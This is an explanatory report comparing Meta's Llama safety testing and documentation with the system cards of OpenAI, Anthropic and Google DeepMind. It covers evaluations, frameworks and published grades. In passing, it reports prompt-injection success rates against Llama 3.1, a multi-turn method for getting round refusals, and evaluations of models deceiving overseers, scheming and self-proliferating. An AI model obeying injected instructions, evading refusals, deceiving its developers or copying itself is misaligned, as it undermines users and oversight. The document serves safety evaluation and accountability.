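# Meta's Llama risk assessments compared with the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

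## The reports being compared

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released between 2023 and 2025. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and store what the model has learned. Meta put the weights of its Llama models online for others to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, kept the weights of their leading models on their own or their partners' servers and offered access to the models. All four companies tested their models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm and published some account of the testing, but these accounts differ a good deal in what they cover and how much they disclose.

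### Open and closed release

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users of a closed model send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs, and have no access to the weights.

The difference matters most after release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists monitoring and enforcement among the company's safeguards and describes a filter that checks the model's speech as it comes out and cuts it off if the voice is not one of a few approved ones. If users find a way round such a filter, OpenAI can change it for everyone at once. It can also close an account or take the model offline. Meta can do the same when it keeps a model on its own servers. For Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes automated systems that monitor live traffic for unexpected problems.

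Meta cannot see what people ask a copy of Llama running on somebody else's computer. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and existing copies would keep working even if Meta took down the download page. Meta recommends that developers use its separate safety filters, such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, but whoever runs the weights can leave them out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta builds safety measures into the model in the later stage of training, when the model also learns to follow instructions. Meta released the version from before that stage as well.

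That leaves the licence. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's public documents on Llama 4, lists the main conditions: companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, and people and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the models that handle images. Such terms bind a law-abiding business but do little to stop someone who is planning a crime.

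Meta often argues that open release benefits safety because outsiders can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of what it can do.

### System cards, evaluations and safety frameworks

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for GPT-4o covers the training data, outside testers' attempts to make the model misbehave, OpenAI's own tests for severe risks, assessments by two outside organisations, and effects on society. A model card is a shorter document of the same kind, often a single web page with technical specifications, test scores and a few paragraphs on safety. Meta never issued a system card for the Llama models in this comparison. It described its safety testing in a research paper for Llama 3.1 and in a model card for Llama 4.

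This report compares the dangerous-capability evaluations in these documents, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm such as a weapons attack or a major cyberattack. Some are sets of exam questions that a computer can mark. In others, experts spend days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. The most expensive kind is the uplift study, an experiment that measures uplift, the difference in performance between people who attempt a task with the model and a control group that has only the internet, textbooks and older AI models.

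A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how a developer will respond to test results. It ties levels of dangerous capability, usually called thresholds, to required safeguards or to not releasing the model at all. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that developers should set thresholds in advance, which makes them harder to change once a model is ready for release. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework is a simple example. OpenAI scored each model low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

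Companies began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised to publish such policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

### The matched sets

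The comparison rests on two groups of models. In each, a Llama model stands beside the leading closed models of the same months.

| Model | Released | Report and date | Length | Release mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summer 2024** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 23, 2024 | Research paper, July 23, 2024 | About 90 pages | Open weights |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | System card, August 8, 2024 | 33 pages | Closed |
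| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 20, 2024 | Addendum to an earlier model card, June 2024 | A few pages | Closed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | May 14, 2024 | Technical report, May 2024 edition | Over 100 pages | Closed |
| **Spring 2025** | | | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 5, 2025 | Model card, April 2025 | One web page | Open weights |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | System card, April 2025 | About 30 pages | Closed |
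| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 22, 2025 | System card, May 2025 | About 120 pages | Closed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | Model card, April 2025; technical report, June 2025 | A few pages, then a long report | Closed |

An earlier pair, from 2023, serves only as background. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March as a closed model with a system card, and Meta released Llama 2 in July with open weights and a research paper.

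Page counts are a poor guide to how much testing a company did. The Llama 3 paper is long because most of it explains how Meta built the models; the safety analysis takes up one subsection. At least the last seven of the 33 pages in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* are credits, references and appendices, and much of the rest covers the risks of a talking model, such as imitating a user's voice. Still, Meta's documentation clearly shrank between the two years. For Llama 4, the European Open Source AI Index (2025), a catalogue of how open AI developers are, found a model card but no peer-reviewed paper.

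Meta reported on its open model, Llama 3.1, more promptly than OpenAI did on its closed model, GPT-4o. Meta's paper has the same date as Llama 3.1 itself. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13 (OpenAI, *Hello GPT-4o*, 2024) and published the system card twelve weeks later. Outside testers were still working on versions of GPT-4o in late June, because the voice features came later than the text.

### Why date and capability both matter

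This report compares documents for models released at about the same time. The four releases of 2024 fall within about ten weeks, and those of 2025 within about eight. Without this matching, some differences would be due to timing rather than to Meta. The system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, would look far more thorough than the Llama 3.1 paper, but the two models were released ten months apart, and in that time companies wrote new safety frameworks, built new tests and learned from one another's reports.

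How capable the Llama models were matters to the comparison, because a developer can reasonably test a weak model less. If a model cannot write a working program, there is little point in paying experts to find out whether it can run a cyberattack, and a short report may be enough. That reasoning does not justify a thin report on a model that equals the best in the world.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The interval in the last column is the range that probably contains the true score.

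| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | none (a reference point of the scale) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 127.2 | 122.6–129.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 128.5–135.0 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
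| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |

Llama 3.1 405B was about as capable as GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. Their scores differ by a fifth of a point, and the interval around each is several points wide. Scores on individual benchmarks were also close. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the Llama model 51%, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores are 85%, 84% and 87%. Llama 3.1 405B ranked second among the 67 models that Epoch tracked at the time. Meta correctly said that the model was close to the state of the art.

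But general ability alone does not determine how dangerous a model is. On Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security exercises, the same page lists Llama 3.1 405B at 8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18%. Two models can have the same average score and still differ noticeably in the one skill that a particular attacker needs, which is a reason to test for dangerous skills directly and not to read too much into the index.

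By the spring of 2025, Llama was no longer tied with its competitors. Llama 4 Maverick scored ten points below Claude Opus 4 and fourteen below o3, and its interval does not overlap with theirs. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at release. It did well on science questions, scoring 67% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model released that month. On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, it scored 16% and GPT-4.1 mini scored 32%. One reason for the gap with the leading models was that Maverick was not a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had been releasing reasoning models since September 2024, and the first of them already scored above Maverick.

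Meta could see that it was behind when it released Llama 4, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already public. Epoch scores o1 at 142.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8. Two other rival models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, came out after Llama 4.

Capability, then, cannot explain any shortfall in Meta's testing of Llama 3.1. For Llama 4 it might explain some.

### Meta's framework of 2025

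Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) took effect on February 3, 2025, six months after the release of Llama 3.1 405B and two months before the release of Llama 4. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented the framework as the company's response to the commitment it had made in Seoul.

The framework covers two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In each domain, Meta names catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and describes threat scenarios, which are ways someone might use a model to cause them. One cyber outcome is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice. One biological outcome is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta includes an outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that people cannot already achieve it with existing tools, so the framework counts only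 marginal risk, the harm a release adds.

Meta then assigns each model to one of three levels:

- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta may release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not make a whole scenario possible. Meta keeps it inside the company and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.

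The critical level is hard to reach because a model must "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, a model that made an attack possible would not be critical if a competitor's model did too. The line between moderate and high is imprecise. Meta acknowledges that there is not yet a scientific way to quantify "significant" uplift, so experts and senior managers decide case by case.

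Meta first checks an early version of the model for the skills that a scenario would require, such as solving difficult hacking exercises. If the model has those skills, Meta tests it further and may run an uplift study; otherwise, training continues.

Meta's choice of tests also depends partly on how it plans to release a model. The framework distinguishes closed deployment inside Meta or its products, limited release to trusted partners, and full release, in which outsiders receive the model itself. Testers are supposed to give the model the tools an attacker could add, and to assess whether the risk would stay within bounds under the planned release. The rule is sensible but loose, because Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, and the framework does not list the tests that a full release requires.

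It is also unclear whether the framework applied to Llama 4. Its introduction limits it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the definition in its appendix covers only models that exceed them. A model in 15th place does neither. Yet Meta's model card for Llama 4 uses the framework's vocabulary, describing the cyber tests as a search for "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes", so Meta seems to have followed at least part of the procedure. Microsoft reproduces the card on its page for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a smaller model than Maverick.

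Meta's newer models are called Muse. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the first of them on April 8, 2026. At the same time, Meta replaced the 2025 document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control over AI systems as a third domain and commits Meta to publishing a report for every frontier release, open or closed.

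## Three views of Meta's reporting

Meta says it tested its open models as much as the risk called for. Several groups that grade AI companies on safety have looked at much the same record and think Meta did much less than its rivals. Some people who have read the rivals' system cards closely doubt that the cards are good enough to use as a standard.

### Meta's case that its testing was proportionate

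Meta published *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) on the day it released Llama 3.1. The post describes an uplift test for chemical and biological weapons, in which Meta and outside experts examined whether the 405B model would help someone plan or carry out an attack better than the internet alone would. The testers concentrated on attackers of low and moderate skill. They modelled several stages of an attack, had experts review the model's output, and considered whether connecting the model to other tools would make it more useful. For cybersecurity, they studied fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, help for human hackers, and attacks that the model runs by itself. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either domain, but the post gives no figures.

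Testing for uplift has an advantage over giving a model an exam, because a model can do well on an exam by knowing what is in textbooks, which an attacker can read anyway. Comparing the model with the internet removes that knowledge from the result. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the documents of eight companies for Epoch AI and found that only Anthropic explicitly claimed to have run uplift trials for biological weapons on its current leading models. They also point out that the Llama 3 trial, like Anthropic's, was text-based, so it could not measure the hands-on laboratory skill that some experts consider the main obstacle to making a weapon.

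Timing also matters. If Meta releases a model that is no more capable than closed models already in wide use, other companies have already tested for the same dangers, and any serious harm has had some time to show itself. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the public had been using GPT-4 for sixteen months. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. The argument is stronger for Llama 4 than for Llama 3.1, which matched its closed rivals. It also assumes that a closed model's record is evidence about an open one, although users could not remove the closed model's safeguards.

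Meta's defenders can also point to the outside scrutiny that open weights allow. According to TIME, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a letter published with Llama 3.1 that open models would be better at avoiding unintentional harm because more people can examine and improve them, as has happened with open-source software. A researcher who doubts Meta's uplift results can repeat the test without asking permission, but only after the weights are released. A company that releases weights may still not be open about everything else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored the five open-weight developers higher on average than the eight closed ones, but placed Meta in the bottom half.

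In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open release as safe. He went further in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is itself the danger. If only one person had a superhuman hacking system, he wrote, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. Defenders, he argued, would usually have the advantage, because governments and large companies can run the same models on far more computing power and sometimes have better models. He worried most about a laboratory training a powerful model and keeping it for itself.

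If Zuckerberg is right, an assessment that counts only the dangers of release omits the dangers of holding a model back, and each month of further testing adds to those dangers as well as costing money. He does not conclude that testing is unnecessary. He proposes that companies give the government copies of new models during training, and he says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

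The argument is much less convincing for biological weapons. More defenders with better software can repair a computer system within days, but nothing comparable protects people from a new pathogen. Zuckerberg recommends humility about this risk. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wants governments to control the physical materials, and says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases begin to appear. After an open release, though, a company can adjust only its next model. Zuckerberg had sounded more cautious a year earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that he gave the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as the reason for his caution.

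### The case that Meta fell short of its peers

The best-known criticism comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect companies' public documents and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies from A to F. The panel for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

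Meta received an F in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The table shows Meta's grades in the July 2025 edition, which looked at Llama 4, and in the July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 2025 | C+ | C | C- | D |
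| Risk assessment, 2025 | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Safety framework, 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ |
| Overall, 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Risk assessment, 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Safety framework, 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- |

The 2025 panel concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made meaningful efforts to find out whether their models posed large-scale risks. It judged that four companies, including Meta, lacked even basic documentation. The Future of Life Institute also compared the model card for Llama 4 with its rivals' cards and noted that Meta had reported testing for weapons and cyberattacks but had published no numbers. Ho and Berg likewise complained that Meta gave no details of the weapons tests beyond a mention of red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

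Meta's written policy scored better than its testing in the 2025 index. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, analysed the companies' safety frameworks for the index, and the panel used that analysis to give Meta a D+, the same grade as Google DeepMind. The gap between the two companies that year was therefore in the tests they reported. Reviewers singled out Meta's provisions for monitoring and for working out how attacks might happen.

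For these critics, open release makes the shortfall worse. The Future of Life Institute panel faulted Meta for releasing full weights because a malicious user can retrain the model to remove its safety protections, and it urged Meta to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They called good reporting "especially critical" for open-weight models because developers often cannot reverse the release. On this view, Meta's 2025 evidence was the thinnest of the four companies' even though its model's open release called for better evidence.

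In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on his website AI Lab Watch in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that Meta used "extremely poor elicitation" on some of its cyber tests, meaning that it did little to bring out what the model could do. When other researchers repeated the tests with more care, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, but he objects that Meta took a low score as a sign of safety when it mostly reflected weak testing.

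The index has weaknesses of its own. The panel works mainly from public documents, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so Meta may have tested Llama 4 more thoroughly than it let on. The panel also plainly disapproves of releasing weights. But that disapproval belongs to a separate grade for current harms. The grade for risk assessment rests on six other things:

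- tests for dangerous abilities
- disclosure of how testers elicited those abilities
- uplift trials
- independent review of the company's own tests
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report flaws

A company could do well on all six and still publish its weights.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 edition, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with more internal and external testing. Reviewers still objected that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions. Zuckerberg announced the board's new role a month later.

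### The case against the closed companies' cards as a yardstick

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose system cards most comparisons treat as the standard that Meta failed to reach. He argues that a report should explain why its results show that a model is safe enough and state what results would have changed the company's conclusion, and that the cards he reviewed mostly did neither.

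His example from OpenAI is the card for o3, which reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the other that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation". OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them just below its threshold for high risk. AI Lab Watch points out that these results look more like evidence that o3 had crossed the threshold, and that OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but readers of the card could not judge it.

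Ho and Berg considered Anthropic's biological testing the most comprehensive of the eight companies they reviewed, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3, but they could not interpret one of its central numbers. In Anthropic's uplift trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, the group with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. The scale may have gone higher, but the system card did not specify its range.

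Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. That is reasonable under uncertainty, but it means the decision did not depend on a clear interpretation of the trial's numbers.

The standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues offers a more systematic check, with 28 criteria on matters such as how many questions a test contains, which version of the model the developer tested, how human experts score, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied this standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three closed models this comparison uses for 2025. Even for its best-documented test, OpenAI fully or partly met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria.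 Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three reports stated what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. One of these comparisons is inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

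A test's format can also hide progress. In its system card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

Companies do have a reason to withhold some details, since a full description of a weapons test could help someone who intends harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive parts to an independent body, which can then vouch for them in the report. But this concern explains only some of the gaps, since publishing the range of a scoring scale, for example, would pose little risk.

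Outside testing does not fully solve the problem either. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper on how evaluators present their work, found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that governments should not rely on or require assessments that lack validity or rigour. By that reasoning, asking Meta to copy its rivals' tests might produce a longer report without improving safety.

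None of this excuses Meta. Critics could find the flaw in Anthropic's threshold because Anthropic had published it. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual biological tests. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, and left out companies that had published too little to compare. They do not name those companies, but a card with no test results, like Meta's for Llama 4, would have given them almost nothing to grade. The closed companies' cards are still a useful record of what Meta's competitors managed to do and disclose at the time, but a poor guide to how much would have been enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers seem to agree. The one who gave Anthropic the highest score in 2025 had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous abilities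 in time.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **Which dangers should a developer test for?** Meta concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Its critics want a wider range, with published results for each danger.
2. **Do tests of autonomy and AI research belong in the assessment?** The three closed developers reported such tests in 2025. The answer depends on whether a model of Llama's ability could plausibly act alone for long or speed up the development of better models.
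3. **How hard must testers push a model before a low score counts as reassurance?** Stein-Perlman thinks all four companies pushed too little. Meta can reply that comparing people with and without the model says more about real attacks than a higher score on an exam.
4. **Can public scrutiny after release replace outside testing before it?** Open weights let far more people look for problems. Testers who get access earlier can still change the decision to release, provided that the company gives them enough time and freedom.
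5. **What should the choice to release weights change?** Critics want stronger evidence for a decision that the developer cannot take back. Zuckerberg wants the developer to count the danger of keeping a powerful model to itself as well.

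## Which dangers each company tested for

In spring 2025, Meta tested for fewer dangers than its rivals and published less about the results, as its critics say. Their criticism is also right for summer 2024 when Meta is compared with OpenAI, but not when it is compared with Anthropic, which published no scores from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two tables below rate how each report covers seven dangers. "Numbers published" means the developer released at least one score, in the text or in a chart. "Tested, no numbers" means it described testing but gave no scores, and "not reported" means its report contains no test for that danger. A dash marks an unrated cell. The persuasion row includes phishing, which is tricking someone into opening a malicious file or giving away a password. The autonomy row leaves out hacking, which has its own row. Deception here means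 a model misleading its developers or evading their oversight.

### Summer 2024

| Danger | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | tested, no numbers | numbers published | tested, no numbers |
| Cyberattack | numbers published | numbers published | tested, no numbers |
| Persuasion | numbers published (phishing only) | numbers published | not reported |
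| Child safety | tested, no numbers | – | not reported |
| Autonomy | not reported | numbers published | tested, no numbers |
| AI research | not reported | numbers published | not reported |
| Deception | not reported | tested, no numbers | not reported |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no column. The Google DeepMind results discussed below concern Gemini 1.0, the generation before it.

OpenAI's report was the broadest of the three, largely because its Preparedness Framework required a rating in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" in persuasion and low in the other three. GPT-4o's overall rating was medium because the framework uses the highest category rating.

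The system card gives figures behind each rating. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It scored 69% on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Its articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writers in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. For deception, the card gives ratings of weak, moderate or strong from Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their overseers, but no scores.

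Meta published most of its numbers on cybersecurity, and on that subject it went into more detail than OpenAI. On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its researchers Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, reported tests of eight separate risks. Four were risks to third parties: phishing, help for human hackers, attacks that the model runs by itself, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. The other four were risks to companies that build products on Llama and to their users. For example, the 405B model suggested insecure code in 31% of one set of tests, and 22% of attempts at prompt injection succeeded against it. (In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text that the model is processing.)

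Some of these results were unfavorable to Meta. The 405B model was the best of those tested at exploiting small vulnerable programs, 23% ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, and the Llama 3 models ran malicious code on request more often than their competitors. Human graders rated the persuasiveness of 405B's phishing at an average of 2.62 out of 5, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B, another open-weight model. Wan and colleagues also listed a limitation of each test and released the automated ones so that anyone could rerun them.

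Meta described the design of its weapons uplift study but published no scores, so readers could not compare the results of the groups with and without Llama 3. Meta also had experts probe the model for child-safety problems but published no figures. It reported nothing on AI research or deception, and nothing on autonomy outside hacking.

Anthropic published much less. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* is eight pages long, with one page on safety testing. Anthropic tested the model on weapons, hacking and autonomy, and set a numerical "threshold of concern" for each in advance. If the model had crossed one, a council of staff and outside experts would have met to decide whether it needed more testing or stronger protection. Anthropic reports that the model crossed none of them, but does not give the thresholds or the scores.

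Anthropic had reason to be brief, because its safety framework required the full set of tests only after a large increase in effective computing power, a measure of how much went into training a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach that threshold. Anthropic's tests of the model were therefore voluntary, and it said it ran them partly to improve its methods. It had already run the full set on an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, and published a separate report on it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new model's abilities had grown in areas relevant to severe harm. Someone comparing the two documents in July 2024 would have learned more about Llama 3.1's hacking ability than about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

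By the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind had tests for several dangers that Meta did not cover. Its report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), covers hacking exercises, more than 360 questions about chemical hazards, multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a test of whether a model would modify the computer systems around it. In March 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, added tests of persuasion and deception, self-proliferation (whether a model could copy itself and keep running), and reasoning about itself. They tested Gemini 1.0 models, according to *DeepMind*, a post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged "early warning signs".

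### Spring 2025

The Gemini column in the next table describes Google's model card as updated on May 9, 2025. The cells for o3 and Claude Opus 4 draw on a danger-by-danger inventory of each company's report that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its July 2025 index.

| Danger | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | tested, no numbers | numbers published | numbers published | numbers published |
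| Cyberattack | tested, no numbers | numbers published | numbers published | numbers published |
| Persuasion | not reported | not reported | category dropped | – |
| Child safety | tested, no numbers | tested, no numbers | – | – |
| Autonomy | not reported | numbers published | numbers published | numbers published |
| AI research | not reported | numbers published | numbers published | numbers published |
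| Deception | not reported | numbers published | numbers published | numbers published |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured autonomy largely by giving their models AI research tasks to do alone, so the same results appear in both rows.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each now published numbers on five of the seven dangers, while Meta published none. This gap opened because Anthropic went from one page without scores to one of the most detailed reports in the industry, and Meta stopped publishing the kind of cyber results it had released nine months earlier.

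In the Llama 4 model card, which Microsoft reproduces, Meta names three "critical risks":

- **Weapons.** Meta used tests designed by experts to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. The heading also mentions radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but Meta describes no tests of attacks with them.
- **Child safety.** Meta filtered the training data, had experts check what the finished model would produce, and extended its tests to prompts with several images and to more languages.
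- **Cyberattack.** Meta worked out which skills an attacker would need, then built challenges to test for them. It looked at whether the model could automate attacks, find and exploit flaws in software, and automate other harmful work.

In the Llama 4 model card, Meta reports no results for any of the three dangers and does not state that the model passed. Readers have to infer from the model's release that Meta considered the risk acceptable. Meta gives specific figures elsewhere in the card, including an estimated 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent from training the two Llama 4 models and benchmark scores to a tenth of a point.

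Meta ran its cyber challenges on Llama 4 and on "peer models" but published neither set of results. The comparison could have supported Meta's argument that releasing Llama 4 added little to what attackers already had, so omitting it weakens Meta's case. Llama 4's weakness relative to the leading models does not explain the omission, because Llama 4 was at least about as capable as Llama 3.1, and Meta had published cyber results for Llama 3.1 at length.

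Meta did describe some safety work outside the card. *The Llama 4 Herd* notes that Meta's announcement introduced Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which imitates a moderately skilled attacker trying to talk a model into bad behaviour over several turns. The method shows how easily someone can get round a model's refusals, but not how much the model could contribute to an attack. That contribution matters more for an open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals.

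The May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail for readers to see which danger was closest and what Google did about it. The model solved 5 of 8 easy hacking challenges, 13 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level of ability that it considers dangerous, and an earlier version of the model had reached the threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards. The later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), confirmed that versions up to mid-June had still not reached any of the dangerous levels.

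The reports on closed models were also uneven in what they covered. Google's own staff ran no open-ended expert tests on chemical weapons and left that subject to outside testers, whose results the card omits. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic tested hacking extensively, with 58 exercises of its own, three simulated networks and the public benchmark Cybench, but had no formal threshold for it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework the week the card came out, although persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. OpenAI, like Meta, therefore reported less on one danger in 2025 than it had in 2024.

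Of the dangers compared here, Meta matched the other companies only on child safety, which it ranked equally with weapons and cyberattack. Google reported only that responses rarely broke the rules in its child-safety tests.

### What the page counts show

The Future of Life Institute also counted the pages in each report on frontier risks, its term for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

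| Report | Total pages | Frontier-risk pages | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | about 1 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May update) | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 30% |

Google devoted about half of its Gemini 2.5 Pro card to frontier risks, while Meta devoted a fifteenth of its Llama 4 card to them. The two cards are nearly the same length, so Meta's decision to publish a short card does not explain the difference.

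The page counts are otherwise rough. Meta's card is a web page, so its length depends on how a browser prints it, and the OpenAI and Anthropic reports each cover two models. The counts also depend on where each company puts its material. Anthropic's 36 pages exclude a 29-page assessment of deception and related behaviour in the same document, and a separate 25-page report on safeguards. Google linked to a 45-page paper with further results on deception. A similar count for 2024 based only on the main Llama 3 paper would have missed Meta's cyber paper.

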